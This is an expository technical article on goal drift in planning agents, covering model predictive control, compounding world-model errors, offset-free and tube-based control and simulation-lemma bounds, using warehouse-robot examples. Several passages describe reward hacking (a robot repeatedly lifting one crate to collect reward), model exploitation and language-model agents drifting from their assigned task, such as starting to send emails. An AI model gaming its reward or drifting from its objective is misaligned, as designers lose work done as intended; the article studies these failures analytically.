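# Goal Drift in Planning Agents with Imperfect World Models

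## Planning many steps and acting on the first

Goal drift is a lasting or growing departure of an agent's conduct from the designer's objective, which is what the people who built or instructed the agent want achieved. Agents that plan ahead can drift in distinctive ways because they use forecasts to choose each action. Such an agent uses an internal model to predict the outcomes of various series of actions and picks the series with the best predicted outcome. It carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. If its forecasts err in the same direction every time, they can distort every choice it makes.

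The method is much older than current AI. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, traces it to the folklore of optimal control and operations research in the 1960s and 1970s. Chemical engineers used it to run industrial processes and named it model predictive control, or MPC. It is also called receding-horizon control because the planning window moves forward with every step. Bertsekas also points out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, has nearly the same architecture. It searches over many moves, then applies a trained evaluation to the position where the search stops. Newer agents often learn their models from data. *ADAPT* (2026), for instance, uses the method with a learned model of a building's indoor climate to control heating and ventilation.

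### A robot with a wall missing from its map

A robot has to carry crates across a warehouse to a packing station. Its state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next: the square it is on, whether it holds a crate, and how much charge it has left. An action is one choice at one time step, such as moving to a neighbouring square. The reward is a number that the designers assign to each step, such as −1 for every move and +20 for a delivery. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

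Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward, combines these parts with others in a Markov decision process. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the other parts as a transition model (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution over starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.9 a delivery worth 20 counts for about 7 if it is ten steps away. A policy's value is the discounted total reward it earns on average. Designers of MPC usually set γ to 1, as Bertsekas notes, and the robot's calculations here also use γ = 1.

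A world model is the agent's internal predictor of what follows from an action in a given state. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and action. According to the survey, specialists in reinforcement learning often mean by the term just a learned transition function with a reward predictor, while other researchers mean a general-purpose simulator that can answer questions about cause and effect. The planning loop needs only the narrower kind, which for the robot is a map and the rule that a move into a free square succeeds.

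Suppose two routes lead to the packing station. On the map, aisle A takes six moves and aisle B takes ten, but the map omits a wall that crosses aisle A just past the third square. According to the map, the fourth move would put the robot on the fourth square, but the real robot would still be on the third, a gap between prediction and outcome called model error.

Roboticists have long worked with maps of this sort. *Sensor-Based Planning with the Freespace Assumption* describes a popular technique in which the robot treats unknown terrain as clear, plans a shortest path and replans when it detects an obstacle in the way. In the version studied in *Fast Replanning for Navigation in Unknown Terrain*, the robot also adds the obstacles it observes to its map. The technique has good performance guarantees on grids but is not worst-case optimal in general.

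### The loop and the quantity it maximises

The planning horizon, H, is the number of future steps a plan covers. With H = 4, one turn of the loop runs as follows.

1. Observe. The robot reads off its current state.
2. Predict. For each candidate series of four moves, the world model produces the four states that would follow.
3. Compare. The planner adds up the predicted rewards of each series, then adds a terminal value, an estimate of everything that comes after the fourth move.
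4. Execute the first move of the best series and discard the other three.
5. Repeat from the state the robot has actually reached.

In symbols, the planner at time t looks for the actions that maximise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r(\hat s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \;+\; \gamma^H\, \hat V(\hat s_{t+H})$$

where the predicted states start from the observed one and each follows from the last through the world model, $\hat s_{t+k+1} = \hat f(\hat s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})$. The hats mark forecasts. If the world model gives probabilities, the planner averages over them. Bertsekas writes the same scheme with costs to minimise, which only reverses the signs.

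For aisle A, the sum is −4 for the four moves plus a terminal value of 18 (two more moves, then the delivery), which makes 14. For aisle B, it is −4 plus 14, which makes 10. So the robot enters aisle A. On the third square its sensor detects the wall, the robot adds it to the map, and the next plan leads three squares back and ten along aisle B. The delivery takes sixteen moves and earns 4, whereas the robot would have earned 10 with a correct map.

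Real planners can rarely score every possible series of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common shortcut called the cross-entropy method. The planner draws many random series, scores them in the model, keeps the best few, draws new ones around those, and repeats. The search returns a series that scored well among those it tried, but a series it didn't try may score higher.

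### Open-loop and closed-loop execution

A robot that planned all six moves of aisle A at the start and carried them out without looking would push against the wall for the last three. It would end with −6 and the crate still in its gripper. This is open-loop execution, in which the agent carries out a whole plan without revising it based on what it observes. MPC is closed-loop because each new plan starts from a fresh observation.

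An agent can also carry out more than the first action of a plan without carrying out all of it. In *AdaReP* (2026), m is the number of planned actions the agent carries out before it plans again. With m = 1, the agent replans at every step. Larger values require fewer calls to the world model, but the agent acts longer on an old forecast. The controller in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) likewise executes the first several actions of each plan.

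Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how much new observations help a planner on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks, with twenty episodes of each. The planner predicted the features of future camera images and chose the actions whose predicted features best matched an image of the finished task. It either received only the first image and then planned from its own predictions, or received a new image after every step. This feedback raised success from 23% to 30% when the planner predicted five steps ahead, and from 36% to 52% when it predicted thirty steps ahead. A new image corrects the planner's estimate of its current state, but errors in that estimate were a small part of the problem with the five-step horizon. The tasks took 16 to 53 steps, so the planner was comparing the result of a short predicted movement with a distant goal.

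### Four forecasts in one formula

The planner maximises a sum containing four forecasts, any of which can be wrong on its own. Some systems keep them in separate components. The planner in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) has a dynamics model, a reward predictor, a terminal critic (a function that estimates the value of what comes after the horizon) and a policy that supplies the actions along the imagined path.

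**How the world responds.** This is $\hat f$, and the missing wall is an error in it.

**How the predicted states score.** This is $\hat r$. In many textbook problems the designers write the reward down and the planner simply looks it up. But in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour*, the reward function is itself a learned model, so the planner adds up guesses about how good each imagined state is. Alrasheed and colleagues isolated this kind of error by removing the first kind altogether. They replaced the learned world model with the real simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly, and scored candidates by the true distance of the hand and the objects from the target. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when they moved the target from five steps away to twenty while the planner went on looking five ahead. At twenty steps the learned model reached 40%, so perfect prediction bought almost nothing.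 Distance is a poor guide because useful actions can increase it for a while, as when a gripper has to swing into position before it grasps. (A distance score of this kind does two jobs at once, since it also stands in for whatever lies beyond the horizon.)

The terminal value $\hat V$ estimates the return after the planning horizon. If the missing wall is moved from the third square to the fifth, every prediction within four moves is correct, but $\hat V$ for aisle A is still 18. The true value is 6, which is the delivery reward of 20 minus one for each of the fourteen moves required (four squares back and ten along aisle B).

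The forecast of **what the agent itself will do after the first step** has no symbol of its own. Part of it is in the plan's later actions, which the planner scores as if the agent were going to perform them, although the agent will discard them and choose again. Another part is in the terminal value, which always assumes some way of behaving after the horizon. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) describes a clear case in TD-MPC, a method that learns a world model, a value function and a policy (the "actor") together. TD-MPC's terminal value is the estimated value of the action that the actor would take at the horizon. At every real step, however, the planner chooses the action, and the actor only supplies proposals.

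An agent can mispredict its own later actions without harm. In rollout, which Bertsekas discusses, the terminal cost is the cost of following a fixed base policy forever. The agent will not follow that policy, because it will plan again, but its total cost will still be finite if its model of the dynamics is correct and the base policy's total cost is finite. The error is dangerous when the agent assumes its later actions will be better than those it will really take. For example, a robot might enter a narrow aisle because it plans to reverse out carefully, then choose a different action once inside.

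One fault can also spoil several forecasts. If the robot computes its terminal values from the same map it uses for its moves, a wall missing from the map corrupts both.

### Three meanings of goal drift

People use "goal drift" to mean at least three things, and they can easily mistake a badly specified reward or incompetence for any of them.

| What happens | In the warehouse | What would put it right |
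|---|---|---|
| The objective stays fixed, but results depart from it | The robot never saves the wall to its map, so every delivery starts with a trip up the blocked aisle | A corrected map |
| The function maximised differs from one step to the next | Every hour the robot schedules recharging for the next hour, because its scoring puts extra weight on any delay in the present one | A scoring rule that ranks the same plans the same way at every step |
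| The goal no longer refers to what the designers meant | The order is "deliver to bay 7"; staff move the packing station elsewhere, and the robot goes on serving bay 7 | An order tied to the packing station |
| Badly specified reward | The designers reward every crate set down, and the robot lifts and lowers one crate all day | A different reward |
| Ordinary incompetence | The gripper drops one crate in fifty | A better gripper |

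In receding-horizon control, the sum the agent optimizes changes at every step because the window moves forward by one. This is harmless if the terminal value is right, since that value already accounts for whatever enters the window later, and the new sum ranks the remaining plans as the old one did. It becomes a problem when the ranking changes. Decision theorists call it time inconsistency when an agent changes its plan without having observed anything unexpected.

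Timing distinguishes an order that has lost its meaning from a bad reward. The order "Bay 7" was correct when someone wrote it, but the reward for setting crates down was wrong from the start, and even a robot with a perfect map would exploit it.

Wrong models and wrong rewards are harder to tell apart from an agent's behavior alone. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation as a case where two transition models rank two policies in opposite orders under the same reward. In reward hacking, two reward functions rank the policies in opposite orders in the same world. The paper proves that for every case of model exploitation, some wrong reward would reverse the order of the same two policies in the true world. An observer who knows only that the agent prefers the worse policy therefore cannot conclude that its model is wrong. However, some cases of reward hacking could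 not be produced by a wrong model. The paper's counterexample compares two policies, each of which takes one fixed action in every state, under a reward that depends only on the action. A wrong reward can reverse their order, but a wrong model cannot, because neither the actions nor the rewards depend on which states the agent reaches.

No sharp line separates incompetence from the case in the first row of the table. A workable test is to ask what would change if the forecasts were correct. The robot with the unsaved wall would stop wasting trips, but the robot with the weak gripper would still drop crates. The same distinction arises in language models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in their reasoning modes, typically appeared to identify the correct goal but struggled to pursue it effectively.

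### One word in four fields

The subject spans control theory, reinforcement learning, decision theory and the study of language-model agents, which do not share a vocabulary. Control engineers usually use "drift" to mean a slow change in a sensor or in the equipment under control, not a change in goals. When a controller does badly because its model is inaccurate, they call the problem model mismatch and measure the loss in performance. *AdaReP* measures it as regret, the controller's cost minus the cost of the best possible course. Related terms include model exploitation and reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and time inconsistency in decision theory.

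"Goal drift" is the standard term only in work on language-model agents, and even there definitions differ. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) instead uses "task drift", which it defines as a shift in the agent's governing objective without permission from an authenticated source. Under that definition, a research agent told to read papers has drifted once it starts sending emails, but a coding agent that updates a related security library while fixing a login bug has only refined its task. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers still have no general criterion for goal drift and no agreed way to distinguish it from acceptable adaptation, such as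 a change of priorities after new intelligence.

Arike and colleagues say they score behaviour and make no claims about what happens inside the agent. Their drift score could therefore rise for any of the three reasons in the table. An agent might have misjudged what its trades would achieve, begun to maximise something else, or kept to a phrase that had lost its meaning. Most newer models show almost no drift on the original test.

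## What replanning corrects and what it cannot

Control engineers have long studied in detail one kind of drift, in which the objective stays fixed but the results are poor. They wanted to know when a controller that plans with a wrong model still brings a machine to its target. Their theory starts with an exact model because the proof for that case shows which step fails when the model is wrong.

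### How a plan has to end

Engineers add limits to the planning formula that no plan may break. With costs in place of rewards, the controller described by Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2017), in *Model Predictive Control*, a standard textbook, looks for the actions that minimise

$$V_H(x,\mathbf{u}) = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) + V_f(x_H)$$

subject to $x_0 = x$, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k)$, limits on every state and action along the way, and $x_H \in X_f$.

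Here f is the world model. The stage cost ℓ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The terminal cost $V_f$ is the terminal value with its sign reversed. The last condition, called the terminal constraint, requires every plan to end inside a chosen region $X_f$.

The warehouse robot shows why a plan needs a prescribed ending. Suppose its battery must never run flat. A plan of H moves can meet this requirement at every step and still leave the robot in a far corner without enough charge to move again. The designers can prevent this by requiring every plan to end at the charging dock, where the robot can stay indefinitely.

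The textbook's general version of the dock has two requirements. From every state in the terminal region, some permitted action must keep the state in the region. The same action must also lower the terminal cost by at least the stage cost of that step:

$$V_f(f(x,u)) \le V_f(x) - \ell(x,u)$$

The terminal cost has to be at least as large as the total cost incurred after the horizon. If it is too small, the controller can lower a plan's calculated cost by deferring costs beyond the horizon.

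### Why a feasible plan today guarantees one tomorrow

Suppose the robot carries out the first move of a plan that ends at the dock. If the model is exact, the robot is now where the plan predicted. It can make a new plan from the remaining H − 1 moves of the old one and add a final move, "stay at the dock". This new plan has the right length, breaks no limit and ends in the terminal region. So if the planning problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step. Engineers call this recursive feasibility.

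The same shifted plan gives the proof of stability. Its cost differs from that of the old plan in two ways. It no longer includes the stage cost of the move just made, and it includes one extra step at the end. The condition on the terminal cost ensures that the extra step adds nothing to the total. The controller will choose the shifted plan or something cheaper, so if V* is the cost of the best plan and x⁺ the next state,

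$$V^*(x^+) \le V^*(x) - \ell(x,u_0)$$

The optimal cost therefore falls at every step by at least the stage cost incurred, which is positive everywhere except at the target. A quantity that behaves this way is called a Lyapunov function. Rawlings and colleagues compare it to the energy of a machine with friction, which decreases until the machine comes to rest. Under some further technical conditions, the falling cost implies that the state converges to the target. *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) surveys stability arguments of this kind.

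Stability here depends heavily on the terminal condition. According to the textbook, a controller that finds the best plan over a finite horizon every time it replans may still never settle.

The argument also assumes that the robot is where the plan predicted it would be. Suppose the charging dock is beside the packing station, six moves away through the aisle with the wall that is missing from the robot's model, and the robot has enough charge for eight moves. The first plan is feasible according to the model. But when the robot reaches the wall, it has enough charge for only five more moves and the way round takes thirteen, so replanning can't produce a feasible plan.

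### A robot on a sloping floor

A smaller example shows what replanning does when a plan always exists. The robot has to park on a mark. Its position x is its distance from the mark, and at each step it can command a move u of any size. The model says

$$x' = x + u$$

But the floor slopes, and the robot rolls one unit forward at every step, so the true dynamics are x′ = x + u + 1. The cost is the sum of squared distances from the mark, with no penalty for moving, and every ten-step plan must end on the mark. Under the model, the best plan is to go straight to the mark and command no further movement.

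From x = 5, that plan is a move of −5 followed by nine zeros. If the robot carries out the whole plan without checking its position, the slope adds 1 at every step and the robot ends at 10, twice as far from the mark as it began. If it replans at every step, the first move takes it to 1. It then plans a move of −1 and expects to arrive at 0, but the slope carries it back to 1. It stays there forever, each time expecting its next move to reach the mark.

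Replanning has turned a growing error into a constant one, which is still goal drift because it persists. Neither the objective nor the model changed. The proof fails at x = 1, where the optimal cost is 1. Under the inequality, the cost should fall to 0 on the next step, but it stays at 1.

Now take away the slope and let the error be in the wheels. The robot travels b units for every unit commanded, while the model still assumes b = 1, so that

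$$x' = x + bu$$

The planner always commands u = −x, which gives x′ = (1 − b)x. Each step multiplies the robot's distance from the mark by |1 − b|, so the robot converges only if b lies between 0 and 2. With b = 0.5, it covers half the remaining distance each time. With b = 1.5, it overshoots, but by less each time. At b = 2, it swings between 5 and −5 indefinitely. Above 2, each step leaves it farther from the mark than before.

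| Case | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of 1, first plan unrevised | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Slope of 1, replanned | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b = 2.5, first plan unrevised | 5 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| b = 2.5, replanned | 5 | −7.5 | 11.25 | −16.9 | 288 |

With b = 2.5, the robot that ignores its sensors makes one bad move and stops, while the robot that replans makes each move worse than the last. Replanning bounds the error from the slope but doesn't remove it. It removes the error from b when b is between 0 and 2, and amplifies that error when b is larger.

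A more cautious controller copes better with wheels that are too strong but is worse at resisting a steady push. If it penalizes moves as heavily as distance, so that the stage cost is x² + u², the best long-run rule is to command about −0.62x. The robot would then still converge at b = 2.5, and at any b below about 3.2. On the slope, it would settle 1.62 units from the mark instead of 1.

Rawlings and colleagues use the same sloping system to compare planning with and without feedback. They penalize moves and distance equally, and an unknown push between −1 and 1 acts at each step. They follow the two extreme cases, constant pushes of +1 and −1. Without feedback, the two paths are 2N apart after N steps. With feedback, the gap approaches 3.24 as N grows, which is twice the 1.62 above.

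### Estimating the error

The robot on the slope has everything it needs to find its mistake. It predicted 0 and found itself at 1. Suppose it treats the difference as a constant push d and adds it to the model:

$$\hat d = x' - (x + u)$$

After the first step, $\hat d = 1$, so at x = 1 the robot commands −2, which takes it to the mark. It then commands −1 at every step and stays there with no offset.

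Engineers call this offset-free control. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) gives two conditions for it. The lowest steady cost must occur at zero error, and when the machine is at rest on its target, the controller must plan no change in its action. The uncorrected robot breaks the second condition. A steady command of −1 would hold it on the mark, but its model leaves out the slope, so at the next step the planner would change the command to 0 and the robot would roll.

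The textbook's general method works the same way as the parking example, but with more variables. The designers add a constant disturbance to the model, an estimator updates that disturbance from the prediction errors, and a separate target selector calculates which steady state and action would cancel it. *IMPACT* (2023) describes a controller of this type for positioning a motor with an inaccurate model and a constant disturbance on its input.

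Rawlings and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't require the real machine to resemble the model at all. The controlled quantities will end up on target if the closed loop is stable and settles, no limit is active at the resting point, and the designers have included as many disturbances as there are measurements. However, the result doesn't establish that the machine will settle.

The choice of disturbances in the model also matters, as their chemical reactor example shows. The controller has to hold a concentration and a liquid level steady, and it also measures the temperature. After ten minutes the inflow rises by 10%, which the controller can't observe directly. With two disturbances in the model, one for each controlled quantity, all three measurements settle away from their targets. With a third disturbance on the outflow, both controlled quantities return to target and only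 the temperature stays off target. Placing the third disturbance on the temperature reading instead doesn't work, because the estimator then can't distinguish a disturbance in the level reading from a real change in the level.

The parking robot can run into the same problem if it has the slope estimator but the real fault is in its wheels. The estimator treats each overshoot as a push and adds a correction for it. The robot then converges only if b is below 4/3, whereas without the estimator the limit is 2. At b = 1.5, the plain replanner approaches the mark through 5, −2.5 and 1.25, while the robot with the estimator goes through 5, −2.5, 5, −6.25 and 8.75. A slower estimator does less harm. If it corrects its estimate by a fraction L of each prediction error, the limit on b is 4/(2 + L), which approaches 2 as L approaches 0, but the robot then takes longer to cancel a real slope.

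An estimator built for the right fault would need only one step to find b. With b = 2.5, the robot commands −5 and moves −12.5, so it can divide the movement by the command, set b to 2.5 and reach the mark on its next move. Both estimators use the same observation but assume different kinds of error, and the designers have to supply that assumption.

Newer methods try to learn more of the mismatch from data, but they still assume some limit on it. For example, the stability analysis in *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) assumes that the mismatch is mild enough for the disturbance estimate to stay within a bounded set.

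### When small errors stay small

Since no model is exact, a stability proof is useful only if it survives small errors. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, a set of lectures, expresses the requirement as an inequality called input-to-state stability:

$$|x_k| \le \beta(|x_0|, k) + \sigma\!\left(\max_j |w_j|\right)$$

The first term depends on where the system started and shrinks to zero with time. The second depends on the largest disturbance w so far, and σ is zero when there is no disturbance. A system with this property eventually stays within a distance set by the size of its errors. The parking robot on the slope has this property, with a disturbance of 1 and a final distance of 1.

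Ordinary MPC often has this property even though it isn't designed to handle disturbances. The proof relies on the cost falling at each step when the model is exact. A small disturbance moves the next state slightly away from the prediction, which slightly raises the cost of the shifted plan. The cost still falls as long as this rise is smaller than the fall the exact model would have produced. Close to the target, the stage cost is tiny, so the fall may be too small to offset the rise, and the state ends up wandering in a small region around the target. Rawlings and colleagues prove this for disturbances below a threshold, in systems with limits on the actions only and a terminal region with some room around the target. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, extend the question to controllers that don't find the best plan, which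 is the usual situation for learned planners with a limited search.

Rawlings says that every control system fails under a large enough disturbance, and his example is the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant.

A recent result deals with wrong models more directly. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, study a controller that plans with a model f while the real system follows g. They measure the mismatch in proportion to the size of the state and action:

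$$\sup_{(x,u)\neq(0,0)} \frac{|f(x,u) - g(x,u)|}{|x| + |u|}$$

If this number is small enough, and the controller meets the paper's conditions on the cost and on how easily the model can be steered, the real system converges to the target exponentially fast. Earlier bounds of this kind generally got worse as the horizon grew and failed for infinite horizons, whereas the paper's bounds hold for every horizon at once. The paper also shows that discounting later costs can increase the mismatch a controller tolerates.

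Their measure distinguishes the parking robot's two faults. The wheel error produces a mismatch of |1 − b|, which vanishes when the robot stands still on the mark, but the mismatch from the slope remains. The main theorem requires the model to be exact at the target, so it doesn't cover the slope. Moldenhauer and colleagues note that if the model is wrong at the target, the assumptions can be relaxed to give practical stability, in which the system settles near the target. For an agent that has to hold a position, a small model error at that position can therefore matter more than a large error far away.

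### A controller that never gets past the first half of its plan

Some stable controllers have no tolerance for error. In *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust*, Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2004) built systems that MPC stabilises when the model is exact, but arbitrarily small disturbances are enough to keep these systems from the target. Their earlier conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), shows that this can happen in problems with limits on the state and in problems that combine a terminal constraint with a short horizon.

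The textbook retells an example of the second type from Andrew Teel, one of the four. The state has two coordinates, and the target is (0, 0). The action u lies between −1 and 1, and the next state is

$$\left(x_1(1-u),\; |x|\,u\right)$$

where |x| is the distance from the target. An action of 1 wipes out the first coordinate and puts the whole distance into the second. An action of 0 leaves the first coordinate alone and wipes out the second. Plans are two steps long and must end exactly on the target. Unless the first coordinate is already zero, only one plan qualifies, which is to play 1 and then 0.

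Replanning works well when the model is exact. From (1, 1), the first action leads to (0, 1.41). The controller then replans. Since the first coordinate is now zero, it chooses action 0 and reaches the goal.

If a disturbance adds 0.01 to both coordinates at every step, the first action leads to (0.01, 1.42). The first coordinate is no longer zero, so the only plan that reaches the target is again to play 1 and then 0. The controller plays 1, the disturbance adds 0.01, and the situation repeats. The second coordinate reaches about 2.4 after a hundred steps and keeps growing without limit. A smaller disturbance only slows the growth.

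Replanning causes the failure here. Each plan is nearly correct, but the controller replans after the first of its two steps and so never carries out the second. If it carried out both steps before replanning, it would reach (0.02, 0.01) after two steps and stay within 0.04 of the target from then on.

The failure comes from a jump in the control law, which gives 0 when the first coordinate is exactly zero and 1 for any other value, however small. Grimm and colleagues showed that a failure like this requires jumps in both the control law and the optimal cost. When the system is linear and its constraints are linear inequalities, the optimal cost has no jumps, so small disturbances cannot destroy stability. Jumps are common in nonlinear problems. Teel notes in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* that the feedback law MPC produces is frequently discontinuous.

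Jumps don't always cause harm. Rawlings proves robustness to small disturbances without assuming that the optimal cost or the control law is continuous. His proof requires a terminal region that surrounds the target, so that a slightly displaced copy of the old plan still ends inside it. In Teel's example, the terminal region is a single point, so almost any displacement makes the rest of the old plan useless.

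### Leaving room for error

Engineers who can't rely on this natural tolerance build a margin into the plan. The most direct way is to require the plan to stay within every limit under every possible sequence of disturbances. This quickly becomes impractical. Rawlings and colleagues estimate that a process control problem could then have more than a million constraints. The requirement is also overly cautious if the plan is a fixed list of actions, because the possible paths spread apart when nothing corrects them. Planning with full feedback rules instead of actions would solve this, but it would take about as much computation as solving the problem for every state in advance.

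Tube-based MPC is a compromise. The controller plans an ideal path $\bar x$ with ideal actions $\bar u$, as if there were no disturbance, and adds a simple correction that pulls the real state towards it:

$$u = \bar u + K(x - \bar x)$$

The real path then stays inside a band around the ideal one, whose width the designers can calculate before the controller runs. The textbook's example is again the sloping floor, with a push anywhere between −1 and 1. With K = −½, each step halves the robot's deviation from the ideal path and the push adds at most 1, so the deviation never exceeds 2. Without the correction, the deviation could grow by 1 at every step.

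The planner then works with tighter limits. If a shelf stands ten units from the mark, the ideal path must stay within eight. If the motor can move the robot at most five units per step, the ideal plan can use only four, leaving the fifth for corrections. An ordinary planner can handle these limits with hardly any extra computation, and the real robot will not hit the shelf under any permitted sequence of pushes.

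Tubes and disturbance estimates solve different problems. A plain tube like this one leaves a steady offset. On a constant slope of 1, the robot would park two units from the mark, farther than it did with the plain replanner. An estimator would bring it back to the mark but wouldn't guarantee that it clears the shelf on the way. A tube can also cover a small error in the wheels. If b is between 0.8 and 1.2 and the motor is limited to moves of five, the resulting error stays within 1. At b = 2.5 the error could be 7.5, and the calculation no longer applies. Rawlings and colleagues warn that robust controllers may fail whenever the real disturbance exceeds the assumed bound, and they advise designers to keep separate systems for detecting faults and recovering safely.

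Finding the bound is especially difficult for learned models. *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control* (2021) considers controllers that plan with a neural network and treats the mismatch between the network and the machine as a bounded disturbance on the output. The guarantee is false if the assumed bound is too small, but a bound that is too large may tighten the limits until no feasible plan remains.

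### What an open-ended agent lacks

These results all depend on conditions that often hold in a factory but usually don't hold for an AI agent with a broad assignment in an office or on the internet.

*Robust stabilization of discrete-time nonlinear systems by certainty equivalence output feedback* (Messina, Tuna and Teel) gives robust stability results for controllers that have only an estimate of the state. But replanning and disturbance estimates both depend on observations that eventually reveal the error. Suppose the floor is level and the robot's wheels are right, but its position sensor always reads one unit too low. The robot parks where the sensor reads 0, which is one unit from the mark. It predicts every reading correctly, so an estimator has no prediction error to use. An agent asked to reduce customer complaints is in a similar position if it sees only the complaints that someone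 logs, because it can predict the log perfectly and still be wrong about the customers.

The theory also takes the cost as given. The proofs assume a stage cost that is zero at the target and show that the system approaches that target. They hold equally well for a wrong target, so an offset-free controller would hold the robot precisely at the wrong position. Where the reward is a learned model, as in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour*, convergence means approaching whatever the learned function rates highest. The designers still have to establish that this is what they want, and feedback does not help them do this.

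Building a tube requires a numerical bound on the model's error, and the proofs for ordinary MPC require the error to be below a threshold. An engineer can run a motor through its range and record the largest discrepancy from the model, but nobody can do the same for an agent's predictions of how colleagues will respond to a proposal or what a change to a large program will break. The wheel example suggests that the error may also grow with the strength of the action. If so, an agent that responds to a disappointing result with a bigger intervention will behave like the robot at b = 2.5, and more frequent replanning would only bring the next overcorrection sooner.

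A coding agent can more easily be given an equivalent of the charging dock, a state it can always return to and stay in. If it works on a separate copy of the program, it can abandon its changes at any point and leave the original as it was. Designers can require every plan to keep that return possible, even if they know little about the rest of the agent's environment. This requirement is only as reliable as the agent's predictions of what it can undo, and some actions, such as sending an email to a customer, cannot be undone.

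## How errors about the environment grow with the planning horizon

Even an agent that replans at every step bases each choice on a forecast several steps long. The forecast gets worse with distance because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state. Zidan and colleagues list compounding prediction errors among the persistent challenges for world models. Reinforcement learning theorists have worked out how much harm a given error per step can do in the worst case.

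### How a small error compounds

Suppose the warehouse robot's wheels slip on one move in a hundred, leaving it where it was, while its model assumes that every move succeeds. The model predicts a single move correctly 99% of the time. If the robot follows a fixed list of moves, the chance that it hasn't slipped after t moves is 0.99^t, which is about 90% after ten moves and 37% after a hundred.

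The usual measure of this kind of error is total variation distance, written δ. For one state and action, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of each possible next state. For the slipping wheels, this is 0.01. The δ of a whole model is the largest value over all states and actions.

The error in a plan's predicted reward grows faster than δ times the number of steps. Suppose every step earns between 0 and 1. The prediction for step t can be wrong only if the real path has already left the predicted one, and the chance of that is roughly tδ while tδ is small. Adding these chances over H steps gives about δH²/2. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the full expression for undiscounted rewards, which is at most

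$$H - \frac{1-(1-\delta)^H}{\delta}$$

when the model has the rewards themselves right. With δ = 0.01, the error can reach 0.44 over ten steps, 1.79 over twenty and 6.90 over forty. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples it.

### The simulation lemma

The standard result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They wanted an agent to explore an unknown environment efficiently, so they needed to know how many visits to a state would make its estimated probabilities accurate enough for planning. The lemma shows that if each transition probability and reward in the model is accurate to within something on the order of (ε/(NTG))², the model predicts the value of every policy to within ε. Here N is the number of states, T is the number of steps that matter under the discount factor, and G is the largest return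 possible in T steps.

The proof separates paths that include a very rare transition from those that don't. Paths with a rare transition contribute little to the total because the robot seldom follows them. On the remaining paths, a small absolute error in a transition probability is also a small proportional error, say a fraction Δ. The probability of a T-step path is a product of T transition probabilities, so these errors compound, and the model's estimate is within a factor of (1 + Δ)^T of the true value.

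Later versions use the total error in each predicted distribution instead of the error in each separate probability. They are easiest to read in terms of the effective horizon, h = 1/(1−γ). A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of h, so h is also the largest value any policy can have when rewards lie between 0 and 1. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If the model has the right rewards, the familiar form of the lemma limits the error in any policy's value to

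$$\delta h(h-1)$$

This bound grows with the square of the horizon, so it eventually becomes useless. With δ = 0.01 and h = 1,000, it allows an error of 9,990 in a quantity that can't exceed 1,000.

Lobel and Parr found the cause in the standard proof, which moves forward one step at a time and lets the model misplace another δ of the probability at each step. After enough steps it has counted more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. They instead followed the overlap, the share of probability that the model and reality still place on the same states. At least a fraction 1−δ of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps at least (1−δ)^t remains. Adding up what can be lost from the rest gives the bound

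$$B = \frac{\delta h(h-1)}{1+\delta(h-1)}$$

| Effective horizon h (δ = 0.01) | Older bound | Tight bound | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 10 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 1,000 |

No bound smaller than B would hold in general, because an example from Lobel and Parr reaches it. In the example, a machine earns 1 at every step forever, but the model gives it a probability δ of breaking down permanently at each step and earning nothing afterwards. The true value is h and the predicted value is h/(1 + δ(h−1)), which differ by exactly B. The false breakdowns have the same effect as heavier discounting. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, they cut the predicted value from 100 to about 50.

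An agent usually wants to find the best policy rather than accurately estimate the value of one policy. If it adopts the policy with the highest estimated value under its model, that policy's true value is at most 2B below that of the truly best policy. This is because the chosen policy's estimated value is at least as high as the best policy's, and each estimate is off by at most B.

### The safe horizon

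An error in value does no harm if the agent still ranks its options correctly, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tight bound to ask when the ranking can go badly wrong. A bad reversal is a pair of policies where one has a higher value by more than ε in reality, but the other has a higher value by more than ε in the model. The paper sets a limit on the size of reversals because it also proves that some are almost unavoidable when the agent has many policies to choose from.

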